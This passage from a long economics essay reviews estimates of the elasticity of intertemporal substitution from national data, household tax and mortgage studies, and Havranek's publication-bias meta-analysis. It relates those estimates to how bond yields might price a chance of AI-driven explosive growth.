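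| Netherlands | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.76 to 0.48 |
| Sweden | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Switzerland | −0.49 | −1.56 | −1.22 to 0.09 |
| United Kingdom | 0.17 | 1.06 | −0.12 to 0.43 |

In the quarterly data, no interval extends above 0.5, and every one includes zero. A longer annual series for Britain allows values up to 0.7, and the one for the United States is uninformative. Share returns are much less useful than interest rates because they are hard to predict. In eight of the eleven countries, the interval based on share returns is infinite. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, since it would mean people prefer uneven spending, so the negative estimates are best taken as noise around a small number.

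According to FORRT's replication record for *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak*, Gomes and Paz reproduced Yogo's results exactly in 2011 but raised doubts about their robustness. Gomes and Paz (2013) then tested whether the return on all American capital, which may be closer to what households really earn than a Treasury bill, still gave large elasticities after dealing with weak instruments. They found that weak instruments remained an important problem. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption Revisited* covers the G7 and a panel of twenty OECD countries. Its single-equation estimates were small and imprecise, as Hall's were, but estimating several equations together, with the restrictions that theory places across them, generally gave larger and more precise values.

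### How a slope near zero can hide a high elasticity

Yogo's explanation of the puzzle assumes that the regression of growth on rates is the sound one. Jonathan Gruber questions this in *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, because whatever moves interest rates over time may be related to how much people want to save. In a recession, for example, frightened households try to save more, and the central bank cuts rates. An economist then sees rates fall without a fall in planned consumption growth, and concludes that people do not respond to rates.

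The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/ψ, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that technology determines growth, so only the interest rate adjusts, and that patience (ρ) and expected growth (g) vary independently from year to year. Regressing g on r then gives a slope of ψ times the share of the variance in r that comes from growth. If ψ is 1.5 and the share is 4%, the slope is 0.06. Regressing r on g with perfect data would give 1/1.5, or 0.67. Yogo's slopes for the United States are 0.06 and 0.68.

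The American figures could therefore come from an economy where ψ is about 0.1 and noise makes the reversed regression unreliable, or from one where ψ is 1.5 and interest rates move mostly because patience changes. Instruments can't distinguish the two if changes in patience last for years, because last year's interest rate then predicts both this year's rate and this year's patience. The low F-statistics for consumption growth are evidence that the reversed regression is very noisy, which makes the first economy more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

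There is also direct evidence against the simple equation that assumes constant patience, and possibly against constant patience itself. Yogo used three versions of the test that rules out candidate values of ψ, and for the United States one of them ruled out every value. Whatever the elasticity, something other than the real rate was predicting American consumption growth. Campbell and Mankiw's households that spend their income could explain this, and so could changes in patience.

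### Elasticities chosen to fit share prices

Finance economists have mostly chosen ψ by simulating a model economy and finding the parameters that make its asset prices look like real ones, instead of estimating ψ from a regression. The best-known example is *Risks for the Long Run* (Bansal and Yaron, 2004). In its model, expected consumption growth has small, long-lasting swings, and the amount of uncertainty about growth also changes over time. With recursive preferences, a risk aversion of 10 and ψ = 1.5, the model can account for high average returns on shares, a low safe rate and the large swings in share prices.

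Several facts about asset prices support a higher ψ in a model of this kind. The safe rate is low, which is hard to explain with a low elasticity (Weil's risk-free rate puzzle). It is also fairly stable, whereas at ψ = 0.5 it would move by two percentage points whenever expected growth changed by one.

Share prices matter most, because faster growth raises them only if ψ is above 1. If ρ is 3% and investors learn that lasting growth will be 2.5% instead of 2%, prices rise by about 8% at ψ = 1.5 and fall by 9% at ψ = 0.5. For investors this averse to risk, greater uncertainty acts like a cut in growth, so it lowers share prices only if ψ is above 1. Shares tend to fall when the economy becomes more uncertain, but a long-run-risk model with ψ below 1 predicts that they rise.

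The model also implies that Hall's estimate of ψ is too low. Changes in uncertainty alter precautionary saving, and therefore the real rate, without changing expected growth, so the regression slope understates ψ, as it does when patience varies.

Critics reply that the high elasticity has little support outside the models that rely on it. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, finds that values above 0.8 conflict with most published estimates, and lists the reasons modelers give for their choices. Bansal and Yaron cited earlier estimates, including Annette Vissing-Jørgensen's work on households, as evidence for an elasticity well above 1, while Rudebusch and Swanson cited the same work in support of 0.5. Colacito and Croce set ψ = 2 partly because that was "consistent with the literature on long-run risks," which is somewhat circular. Bansal and two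 coauthors estimated the elasticity at 2.43 in 2007, but with a standard deviation of 1.3, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out much.

Beeler and Campbell (2012), in *The Long-Run Risks Model and Aggregate Asset Prices*, criticize the model's predictions. If small swings in expected growth drove share prices, share prices should predict consumption growth, but they predict it much less well than Bansal and Yaron's calibration implies. The model also can't explain why movements in real rates don't lead to predictable movements in consumption growth, which was Hall's original finding.

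Their last objection concerns inflation-linked bonds. A long-term bond gains value when growth prospects worsen and rates fall, so the model's very risk-averse investor treats it as insurance and accepts an extremely low yield. Actual long-term yields on these bonds have been higher than the model implies, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model's elasticity to interpret those same yields.

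In this literature, an elasticity of 1.5 is calibrated together with a risk aversion of 10. Putting that elasticity into a formula with standard utility changes the risk aversion to 0.67. This matters a great deal for AI, because high risk aversion removes most of the premium for explosive growth.

### What national data can rule out

Hall's averages over five-year periods, from 1921 to 1940 and from 1946 to 1983, are probably the most useful evidence because they smooth out most of the surprises. Real returns on Treasury bills ranged from about −5% to +5%, yet consumption growth stayed close to 3% in all but three of the twelve periods. With constant patience, a ten-point range in rates should have produced a fifteen-point range in planned growth if ψ = 1.5, but only a two-point range if ψ = 0.2. The data therefore rule out a high elasticity combined with constant patience. Using 1.5 means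 attributing most of the movement in real rates over those decades to something other than expected growth, which is a reason to doubt that an AI premium of 0.6 points could be detected in today's yields.

A very low elasticity is hard to reconcile with the level of interest rates rather than their movements. At ψ = 0.1, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 21%, compared with 2.75% in March 2026. Precautionary saving could in principle close this gap, but under standard utility, consumption growth would need a standard deviation of about six percentage points a year. With a more normal two points, the rate falls only to 19%.

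Even at an intermediate value of ψ = 0.5, five-year growth rates should have ranged over five points, and time preference has to be slightly negative to match today's yields. If patience is constant, no single elasticity fits both the level and the movements of real rates. National data are therefore strongest as evidence against the constant ρ that the simplest timeline calculations assume. They are much less useful for choosing between an elasticity of 0.2 with noisy data and one of 1.5 with shifting patience. That choice requires data on people who face different interest rates at the same time, for instance because they pay different taxes.

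## Choosing an elasticity from households, taxes and mortgages

Two households can face different real interest rates on the same day. One may keep 85 cents of each dollar of interest after tax while the other keeps 60, or one may pay a higher mortgage rate because its loan is slightly larger. Comparing such households avoids much of the problem with national data, because a recession or a change in the public mood affects both. Estimates of the elasticity still range from about 0.1 to 4. Most of the low estimates come from ordinary borrowers and shoppers, and most of the high ones come from business owners and the very rich.

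### Stockholders, bondholders and everyone else

The Euler equation only holds for someone who is free to save a little more or less at the given interest rate. A household with no savings and an overdraft may not respond to a rise in the Treasury bill rate, even if it would be willing to postpone spending. *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Vissing-Jørgensen, 2002) therefore used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to estimate the elasticity separately for people who owned the asset and people who did not. The estimates were 0.3 to 0.4 for stockholders, 0.8 to 1 for bondholders and close to zero for people who held neither. Among both stockholders and bondholders, the elasticity was higher for those with larger holdings.

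The bondholders' figure has the same weakness as the national estimates, although it looks like the natural one for AI timelines. Every household in the survey faced the same Treasury bill rate in a given month, so the estimate still depends on changes in rates over time, and shifts in patience can distort it.

Precautionary saving can also make the elasticity look too low. Higher rates lead people to build up wealth, which makes their future spending less uncertain. They then have less reason to hold back now, so their consumption grows more slowly. In an economy Fatih Guvenen simulated in 2003, controlling for this effect doubled the estimated elasticity.

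### American taxes on capital income

Jonathan Gruber's *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* uses the same survey, from 1980 to 2001, but gets its variation in interest rates from the tax system. If Treasury bills pay 5%, a household taxed at 15% on its interest earns 4.25% after tax, and one taxed at 40% earns 3%.

Tax rates depend on income, and people with high incomes may differ in patience. Gruber therefore predicted each household's income from characteristics such as education, age and marital status, and computed the tax rate on the predicted income. The regression controlled for the year, the state and each of 100 steps in the income distribution, separately by tax filing status. The remaining variation in tax rates came only from changes in tax law that affected some states or income groups more than others.

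The resulting elasticity was 2.03 with the Treasury bill rate and 2.24 with an average return on the assets that people at each income level own. The main argument for the method is that these two estimates agree. When Gruber used past interest rates as instruments instead, the estimates with the same two measures were 2.6 and 0.33.

The estimate is imprecise, though, and Gruber could not rule out an elasticity of 0.75. The differences in after-tax rates are small compared with the noise in household spending. When bills yield 5%, a ten-point difference in tax rates changes the after-tax return by half a point a year. At ψ = 2, that changes consumption growth over the survey's nine-month window by 0.75 points. Some households in the survey reported that their spending had more than doubled in that time.

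The estimate may also be biased upward. High taxes absorb part of any swing in income, which reduces precautionary saving and slows consumption growth, and the regression attributes this slowdown to the lower after-tax return. To test for this, Gruber added the tax rate on wages, which should capture most of the insurance effect, and the estimate barely changed.

Employer contributions to American 401(k) retirement accounts create much larger differences in returns. A worker whose employer adds 50 cents to each dollar contributed earns 50% immediately. Engelhardt and Kumar (2008), in *The Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, estimated an elasticity of 0.74 from these plans, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.21. They used the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans, so the result may not carry over to younger workers. Many people also keep their initial contribution,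 which would make them look less willing to shift spending over time than they are.

### A Japanese sales tax

In April 1997 Japan raised its consumption tax from 3% to 5%, a change it had announced well in advance. Prices including tax rose by about 1.9% overnight, so money held from March to April lost 1.9% of its purchasing power. The annualized real interest rate for that month was about −20%.

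Cashin and Unayama (2012), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, used a monthly household survey to measure how much spending people moved forward before a VAT increase. In *The Intertemporal Substitution and Income Effects of a VAT Rate Increase* (2016), they attributed about three-quarters of the shift to durable and storable goods. That part has nothing to do with ψ, because someone who buys a refrigerator in March still uses it for the next ten years. The elasticity has to be estimated from the rest, such as spending on haircuts and restaurant meals.

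The elasticity estimated from the Japanese data was 0.21 and not significantly different from zero. At that value, spending on haircuts and meals should fall by about 0.4% between March and April, compared with 1.9% at ψ = 1. Few people would reschedule a dinner to save 2%, but over twenty years the same people can choose a smaller house or a later retirement. The yield on a long-term bond depends on choices over decades, and the Japanese data contain almost no information about those.

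### What a mortgage notch reveals

In Britain, the interest rate on a mortgage depends on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the house. The rate jumps at certain thresholds, such as 75%, and a borrower just over the threshold pays the higher rate on the whole loan. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution using mortgage notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) studies households that were replacing an existing mortgage. They already owned a house, so they mainly had to decide how much to borrow against it, whereas someone buying a first home could also get under the threshold by choosing a cheaper house.

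In a made-up example, a house is worth £200,000, and the lender charges 3% interest on loans of up to 75% of its value, or £150,000, and 3.25% on the whole of any larger loan. A family that wants to borrow £155,000 could borrow £5,000 less and save £537.50 a year in interest, a return of 10.75% on the money it goes without. The return is 7% for a family £10,000 above the threshold and 78% for a family £500 above it.

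Families that would have borrowed slightly more than £150,000 therefore cut their loans to exactly that amount. Loans pile up at the threshold, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap just above it. The width of the gap depends on the elasticity.

Suppose the mortgage deal lasts two years. The family would otherwise spend £60,000 over those two years and £60,000 over the next two, and apart from the notch its impatience exactly offsets the interest rate. If it borrows D pounds less, it spends D less now, and later has D plus the £750 it saved by avoiding the higher rate on the first £150,000. It will do this as long as

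u(60,000 − D) + u(60,750 + D) > 2u(60,000)

where u is the utility of spending over two years. The largest D that satisfies the condition is the most the family will give up to reach the threshold.

| Elasticity ψ | Most the family will give up | Width of the gap, in points of loan-to-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | £1,770 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | £4,380 | 2.2 |
| 1 | £6,340 | 3.2 |
| 2 | £9,110 | 4.6 |

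To measure the gap, a researcher estimates how many families would have borrowed each amount without the notch, then counts the extra families at the threshold. If 1% of families would have borrowed within each percentage point of loan-to-value, an excess of 0.9% of families at the threshold implies an elasticity of 0.1, and an excess of 3.2% implies an elasticity of 1.

Best and colleagues found large bunching and clear gaps around the notches, and estimated ψ from them using a much richer model of borrowers who refinance repeatedly. The average elasticity was about 0.1, with little variation across the population. Bunching can be large even when the elasticity is small, because the return from borrowing less at a notch is so high that even people who strongly dislike uneven spending will accept a small cut.

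The main worry is that some families fail to respond to the notch because they don't know where the thresholds are or can't find the cash in time. In the example, D grows roughly with the square root of ψ, so an error in the measured gap produces a proportionally larger error in ψ. If the true elasticity were 0.5 and half of the families didn't respond, a researcher who assumed everyone did would estimate about 0.14.

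The usual correction uses the number of families who borrow just above the threshold. Almost nobody who understood the terms would pay 78% a year to borrow another £500, whatever their elasticity. So if half as many families borrow there as would without the notch, presumably half are not responding to it, and the researcher can double the measured bunching. This assumes that families £5,000 above the threshold are as likely to notice it as families £500 above it. A mortgage broker is more likely to mention the threshold to a client who is about to miss it by £500, so the correction may be too small and the true elasticity higher.

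A second possible error works in the opposite direction. A family with £5,000 in savings can use it to reduce the mortgage without spending any less, so some of the bunching does not reflect a change in consumption. The estimate also depends on the assumed time period. If the family in the example made its sacrifice over one year and enjoyed the benefit over the next, the £1,770 would imply an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

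Best and colleagues report that the estimate stays small when they allow for inattention, limits on borrowing, uncertainty and the use of savings. In the example, a researcher would mistake an elasticity of 1 for 0.1 only if about 70% of families ignored the notch and the researcher didn't notice. Mistaking 0.3 for 0.1 would require just under half of them to ignore it. So the mortgage data are strong evidence against an elasticity near 1 for these families, but weaker evidence for 0.1 over 0.3.

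### Norwegian and Danish taxes on wealth and dividends

A 1% yearly tax on wealth lowers the return on savings by about one percentage point. This makes saving less attractive (the substitution effect), but people also need to save more to afford the retirement they had planned (the income effect). For someone who lives off savings, the two effects cancel when the elasticity, ψ, is 1. If the tax makes people save more, their elasticity is probably below 1.

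*Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring, 2024) compares similar households on either side of boundaries in Norway where the tax value of housing jumped, so that they owed different amounts of wealth tax. For each extra krone of tax, households saved 3.76 kroner more a year, enough to cover both the current tax and future ones. This implies a low elasticity.

A higher house valuation does not always change the return on saving. A household that already pays wealth tax gets a larger bill, but the tax on its next krone of savings stays the same. Part of the extra saving is then a reaction to being poorer, and researchers have to separate out this part before they can identify ψ from the data.

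Holm, Jamilov and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, also in Norway, in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution using Dividend Tax News Shocks*. Until 2006 Norwegians paid no personal tax on dividends, apart from a temporary one in 2001. A government commission proposed a 28% tax in February 2003, the government announced it in March 2004, and it took effect in January 2006. Business owners therefore knew for two or three years before the tax began that their future returns would be lower.

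What they did in those years depends on whether ψ is above 1. Take someone with savings W and no wages who lives for three periods and, for simplicity, is not impatient. If savings grow by a factor R₁ between the first two periods and R₂ between the last two, spending in the first period is

C₀ = W / [1 + R₁^(ψ−1) + (R₁R₂)^(ψ−1)]

At ψ = 1 the person spends a third of W whatever the returns are. If each period is about a decade and R₁ is 1.5, news that R₂ will be 1.25 instead of 1.5 immediately raises spending by 4.5% at ψ = 1.6 and lowers it by 2.5% at ψ = 0.5. A rise in spending before the tax takes effect therefore points to an elasticity above 1.

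Holm and colleagues compared private business owners who relied heavily on dividends with owners who received none. The first group raised its spending by about 6% relative to the second in 2004, then cut it by about 5% for years after the tax arrived. They fitted a model to this spending pattern and estimated an elasticity of 1.59, significantly above 1.

Measuring spending is the hard part. The Norwegian registers record income and wealth, so Holm and colleagues calculated spending as the income people had not saved. Before 2006, owners took out large tax-free dividends and then put much of the money back into their firms as loans or new capital. The calculation accounts for these dividends and reinvestments, but not for money that owners hid abroad. Hidden savings would be counted as spending before the tax, and if owners later lived off them, measured spending would be lower afterwards.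 A high elasticity would produce the same pattern.

Holm and colleagues also describe research by Jakobsen and coauthors on Denmark's 1989 wealth tax reform, which implies an elasticity of 2 to 4 for the richest households. The estimate is based on growth in reported wealth, so tax avoidance is again a concern. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023) notes that most studies of wealth taxes cover the very top of the distribution, where evasion is more common and about half of the top 0.1% own businesses. If rich Danes reported more of their wealth after the tax cut, some of the measured saving was wealth they already had.

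The two Norwegian results could both be right. Ring's households belong to roughly the richest tenth, a much broader group than business owners with large dividends. Holm and colleagues suggest that business owners are more willing to shift spending and that a 28-point tax rise is hard to ignore.

### Survey answers and life-cycle models

Asking people how much they plan to spend avoids the problem of unexpected shocks. Crump and coauthors used the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumer expectations to relate people's expected spending growth to the real interest rate they expected, and found an elasticity of about 0.5. The estimate is vulnerable to errors in expected inflation, because a respondent who overestimates inflation will report a lower real rate and may also misjudge real spending growth.

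Calvet and coauthors instead fitted a life-cycle model of saving with recursive preferences to Swedish wealth records. The estimated elasticity averaged about 1, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and was almost unrelated to risk aversion, although standard utility ties the two together. Patient households and households with a high elasticity both accumulate wealth when returns are good, so the method has trouble distinguishing them, and how it separates patience from elasticity depends heavily on the model.

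The next table shows how much these differences change the AI yield premium on a 30-year bond, assuming standard utility as before and a 3% yearly chance that growth rises from 2% to 5%.

| Whose behavior | Elasticity ψ | AI yield premium, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British mortgage borrowers | 0.1 | 2.65 |
| Japanese shoppers | 0.21 | 2.24 |
| American stockholders | 0.35 | 1.79 |
| American consumers, survey | 0.5 | 1.45 |
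| Older Americans with 401(k) plans | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| American bondholders | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Norwegian business owners | 1.59 | 0.58 |
| American taxpayers | 2.03 | 0.46 |
| Richest Danes | 2 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.24 |

### Whose elasticity sets the price of a bond

If the elasticity does rise with wealth, which number to choose from the table depends on who buys long-term government bonds. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013), which compares estimates from many studies, also found evidence of the rise. Estimates for rich households or asset holders were 0.21 higher on average, and the mean of all estimates was 0.5. Countries where 10 percentage points more of the population owned shares had elasticities about 0.24 higher. The pattern is loose, however, since the average for Sweden, where share ownership is common, was only 0.1.

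One explanation for richer households' higher elasticity is that poor households spend most of their money on food and rent, which they can't postpone, while rich ones can put off a holiday or a new kitchen. If so, AI would raise the elasticity by making people richer. The rise in real interest rates after AI arrived, and the premium in rates before it, would then both be smaller than today's elasticity suggests.

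When several groups of households trade the same bond, the real rate depends on all of them. Each group plans consumption growth equal to its elasticity, ψ, times the gap between the real rate and its own rate of time preference, and these plans must add up to what the economy can produce. The relevant elasticity is therefore an average weighted by each group's spending. Weighting by wealth would be wrong because a billionaire may own as much as a whole town but consume much less.

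Suppose 80% of savers' consumption belongs to households with ψ = 0.2 and 20% to households with ψ = 1.5. The average elasticity is 0.46, so a known three-point rise in growth raises the real rate by 6.5 points. The more flexible households respond to the higher rate by saving more, so their consumption grows faster. If the two groups' consumption had previously grown at the same pace, ten years of faster growth would raise the flexible group's share from 20% to 34%. The average elasticity would then be 0.64, and the real rate would be up by only 4.7 points. Yields on long-term bonds therefore depend more on the flexible households than yields on short-term bonds do.

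For households that hold bonds by choice, an elasticity of about 0.5 to 1.5 seems reasonable on this evidence. The British mortgage estimate is probably the most carefully identified, but people borrowing against their homes are unlikely to be choosing between a 30-year Treasury bond and more spending. The estimates for business owners come from people who have the wealth to buy bonds but keep most of it in their own firms.

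Many bonds do not belong to households. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match promised payments, the Federal Reserve buys them to influence the economy, and foreign governments buy them to manage their currencies. None of these buyers has an elasticity of intertemporal substitution in the ordinary sense. They buy on behalf of people who do, but pensioners who expect advanced AI rarely tell their funds to sell bonds.

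When official buyers hold down a bond yield, the Euler equation still applies to households that can freely buy and sell the same bonds, but the yield no longer measures how fast they expect their incomes to grow. Suppose these households have ψ = 1 and ρ = 1%, they learn that their incomes will grow by 5% a year, and official buyers hold the real yield at 2.75%. At that yield, the households prefer to borrow or sell bonds and spend some of their future income now, so they plan for consumption growth of only 1.75%. Anyone who put the yield into the Ramsey rule would conclude that they expected growth of 1.75% instead of 5%.

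This has a limit worldwide, because these households can consume more today only if someone else consumes less. Foreign governments that buy bonds with their citizens' savings hold down consumption at home, and can keep doing so for a long time. The yield may also be a poor guide to average growth if the households that hold bonds expect AI to make other people rich but not them.

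## Correcting the published estimates for publication bias

Averaging all the published estimates gives about 0.5 and avoids choosing between estimates from mortgage borrowers and business owners. The errors of individual studies would roughly cancel if economists published low estimates as readily as high ones, but they almost certainly don't. After correcting for this, Havranek gets an average near zero for national data and 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own assets.

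### How a true elasticity of zero can look positive

A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets −0.4 will suspect a mistake and may try other instruments or a different sample. A researcher who gets 1.2 is less likely to, because theory sets no upper limit. Each decision is sensible, and Havranek thinks discarding a negative estimate can even improve an individual paper. But when the true elasticity is small, noisy data produce negative estimates quite often, and if most researchers discard theirs, the average of the remaining estimates is too high. Researchers and journals also prefer statistically significant results, which usually means estimates at least twice their standard error. Noisy data make standard errors large, so only large estimates are significant.

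Suppose the true elasticity is zero and 600 teams try to measure it. Because some teams have better data than others, 200 have a standard error of 0.1, 200 have 0.4 and 200 have 1.0. The table gives the average published estimate under three publication rules.

| Standard error | Everyone publishes | Three quarters of negative estimates vanish | Only positive, significant estimates appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
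| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.48 | 2.34 |
| All published estimates | 0 | 0.24 | 1.17 |

A funnel plot shows the pattern. Each dot is an estimate, with its value on the horizontal axis and its precision (one divided by the standard error) on the vertical axis. If researchers publish every estimate, the dots form an upside-down funnel, narrow at the top, where precise estimates cluster around the true value, and wide at the bottom. If they leave out the negative estimates, the bottom left of the funnel empties out. The top hardly changes, because estimates with a standard error of 0.1 are seldom far from zero in either direction.

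In both columns with selection, the average published estimate is proportional to the standard error, so a line through the three groups correctly gives zero at a standard error of zero. The slope depends on which estimates researchers leave out. Dropping most of the negative estimates raises the average by about half a standard error, while requiring statistical significance raises it by 2.3 standard errors.

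### Havranek's 2,735 estimates

Havranek searched Google Scholar for published papers that estimate the elasticity from a consumption Euler equation, and found 169 papers from 1981 to 2012 with 2,735 estimates. He left out about 200 unpublished papers because coding 30 features of each study by hand was already a lot of work. The simple average is 0.5, excluding estimates above 10 in absolute value. Using only the median estimate from each study raises the average to 0.7. The 42 studies of household data average 0.8, and the 33 studies in the five leading economics journals average 0.9. Someone who relied on these averages without correcting for publication bias would choose an elasticity of about 1, as Chow and colleagues do.

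To correct for selection, Havranek fitted this line to the estimates:

estimate = ψ₀ + β · (standard error) + error

The constant ψ₀ is the corrected mean, the average estimate expected from studies with no sampling error. The slope β measures selection. It should be zero if researchers publish whatever they find, and about 2 if the true elasticity is zero and all researchers want a significant positive result. Precise estimates get more weight, and the main version compares only estimates from the same study, which removes differences between research teams.

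The estimated slope is 2.1 and the constant is 0.01. On the fitted line, published estimates average 0.54 when their standard error is 0.25 and 0.12 when it is 0.05.

| Estimates included | Simple average | Slope β | Corrected mean ψ₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| One median per study | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Household data | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Five leading journals | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

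So the correction removes about four fifths of the average even for the leading journals, which is drastic but not unusual in economics. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) covers more than 68,000 meta-analyses and finds that economics was the worst affected of the four fields it compares. Correcting for selection cut the median probability that an economic effect exists from 99.9% to 29.7%.

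Havranek added indicators for household data and for estimates restricted to the rich or to people who own assets. The corrected mean is then 0.02 for national data, 0.22 for households in general and 0.36 for asset holders (95% interval 0.33 to 0.39). That last interval looks too narrow for a literature in which economists disagree by a factor of ten. Havranek also added all 30 features of the studies and computed what a study would find if it followed the best current practices, such as using older instruments, measuring spending on nondurable goods and separating the elasticity from risk aversion. That gives 0.33, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8, and Havranek recommends using one third.

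The claim that values above 0.8 conflict with the bulk of the evidence comes from the top of that second interval. The claim is weaker than it may appear, because the interval describes uncertainty about an average and doesn't limit the elasticity of any particular group of households. The interval also includes zero. Only about 150 of the 2,735 estimates are for asset holders, and the data end in January 2013, before the British mortgage study and both Norwegian tax studies.

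Correcting the elasticity from the published average of 0.5 to one third raises the AI yield premium. If there is a 3% chance each year that growth rises from 2% to 5%, the premium on a 30-year bond increases from 1.45 to 1.84 percentage points.

### How much of the bias is certain

It is hard to dispute that some selection took place. Havranek plotted the ratios of estimates to their standard errors and found too few just below the level needed for significance at 5%. The number of estimates jumps at the 10%, 5% and 1% thresholds. These thresholds are statistical conventions, so nothing about households or interest rates can explain the jumps.

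The size of the bias is much less certain. Havranek notes that 80% of the estimates are positive. If the true elasticity were zero, half of all estimates should be negative, so as many as 1,641 negative estimates, three quarters of those obtained, would be missing from the literature. But if the true elasticity were 0.2 and the typical standard error 0.25, only 21% of estimates should be negative. That is close to the 20% in the literature, so none need be missing.

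A true value of zero everywhere also doesn't easily explain the largest ratios of estimates to their standard errors. Half of the positive estimates are more than twice their standard errors. Havranek calculates that if the true value were zero, researchers would have to discard 90% of all their estimates to produce this result. The average ratio is about two, even though a fifth of the estimates are negative and another two fifths are positive but insignificant, so the significant ones must have ratios of around 4.5. If the true value were zero, the ratios of estimates that were significant by chance would average only 2.4. Either some of these studies measure a real response or their standard errors are too small. I would guess both are true, and Havranek's results for household data agree with the first.

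### Differences between countries

Havranek and colleagues used the same 2,735 estimates to study why the elasticity seems to differ between countries. The estimates cover 104 countries, though about half are for the United States. Among the six countries with more than 50 estimates, the average estimate is 0.9 for Japan, 0.6 for the United States, 0.5 for Britain, 0.4 for Canada, 0.2 for Israel and 0.1 for Sweden.

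They ran a very large number of regressions with different combinations of the 30 study features and averaged the results, giving more weight to the regressions that fitted better. Two country characteristics mattered. Going from the poorest country to the richest raises the predicted elasticity by 0.68, and going from the lowest share of stock owners to the highest raises it by 0.93. The stock ownership result is more robust, although it rests on only 28 countries. The effect of a 10 percentage point increase in ownership shrinks from 0.24 to 0.18 when the regressions can leave out country characteristics. The effect of income becomes small and uncertain once stock ownership is in the regression. Access to credit, the level of real interest rates and the rule of law made little difference.

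These country averages are not corrected for selection. Havranek and colleagues believe that selection does not vary systematically between countries, so the comparison would hold even if every average is too high. But the average of 0.9 for Japan may reflect the studies' methods more than the behavior of Japanese households. The estimates from the 22 studies behind it differ so much that their ranges often don't overlap. Yogo's estimate for Japan was −0.04, and the sales tax study found 0.21.

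### Standard errors that rise with the estimate for other reasons

The correction assumes that, without selection, an estimate has nothing to do with its standard error. In this literature that is often false.

About a third of the estimates come from the reversed regression, which estimates 1/ψ. An estimate b with standard error s converts to an elasticity of 1/b with a standard error of s/b². Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, and two studies estimate 1/ψ with the same standard error of 0.7. One gets 2.7 and the other 1.3, on either side of the true value of 2. The first study's elasticity is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.10, and the second's is 0.77 with a standard error of 0.41. A line through the two points reaches a standard error of zero at an elasticity of 0.25, so the corrected mean is half the true value even though both studies were published.

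The choice of asset has a similar effect. Share returns vary much more than Treasury bill returns, which makes the standard error small, and they tend to give small elasticities. Hall's two estimates from survey forecasts, for example, were 0.35 with a standard error of 0.34 using Treasury bills, and 0.07 with a standard error of 0.05 using shares. A line through these estimates, plotted against their standard errors, has a slope of about 1 and a constant of 0.02, which looks like selection around a true value of zero even though Hall reported both.

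Comparing estimates within the same study doesn't help here, since these are exactly the alternatives that a single study reports side by side. The two meta-analyses give some idea of the scale. In the country study, which doesn't use standard errors, the reversed regression adds 0.53 to the reported elasticity, and using share returns subtracts 0.34. When Havranek includes the standard error, both effects nearly disappear. Havranek's 2015 journal version concludes that selective reporting dwarfs the effects of methods, apart from the choice between household and national data. But the standard error may be standing in for the method. (The two regressions also weight the estimates differently, so this is only a rough comparison.)

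However, the slope is 3.0 when Havranek compares study averages, higher than the 2.1 within studies. Differences between specifications inside one paper can't produce that result.

Weak instruments are another possible cause. In *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021), Keane and Neal show that the standard errors of two-stage least squares estimates tend to be too small in the samples where the estimate is closest to the biased result of an ordinary regression. In *Robust Inference for the Frisch Labor Supply Elasticity* (2023), they show how this affects a related parameter, the response of working hours to wages. They estimate it at 0.60 for young American men, but the estimate is insignificant under the usual test because the ordinary regression is biased downward.

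For the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, it is unclear whether Havranek's slope overstates or understates selection. Errors in the measured interest rate pull a plain regression towards zero. Small elasticities would then look too precise, and the funnel would lean to the right even without selection. Surprise inflation has the opposite effect, and in the country study plain regressions gave elasticities about 0.4 higher than other methods did. If that is typical, weak instruments make large elasticities look too precise, and the slope understates selection.

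Some estimates have no meaningful standard error. Most of Yogo's valid intervals based on share returns were infinite, but a meta-analysis needs a finite standard error for each estimate. The valid intervals are also easy to miscalculate. *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification* (2026) returns to Yogo's equation and finds that the usual procedure, which tests candidate values on a grid, can miss part of an interval or fail to detect that it is unbounded.

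### Newer corrections

The straight line is known to give too low a corrected mean when the true elasticity is above zero. If the true elasticity in the invented example were 0.3 and only positive, significant estimates were published, the published averages would be 0.33, 0.98 and 2.38, from the most precise teams to the least. The most precise teams usually get significant results anyway, so their average has little bias, and the relationship between the published average and the standard error is curved. A straight line fitted with more weight on precise estimates gives a corrected mean of 0.11. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 0.30, the right answer. But if the true elasticity is zero, the squared version gives 0.23.

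Meta-analysts therefore usually fit the straight line first and switch to the square only if the constant is clearly different from zero, a procedure called PET-PEESE. Havranek's constant for national data is too close to zero to justify switching. For household data it is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.055, so PET-PEESE would use the square, and the corrected mean would probably be higher than 0.17.

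Other methods discard most of the estimates. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes one that keeps only the most precise tenth, and another that keeps only estimates with at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a true elasticity of 0.3, the second rule requires a standard error of about 0.11 or less. Of Hall's eight estimates, only the estimate of 0.07 from forecasts of share prices would remain. Both methods select estimates by precision, so they favor whichever designs happen to produce small standard errors.

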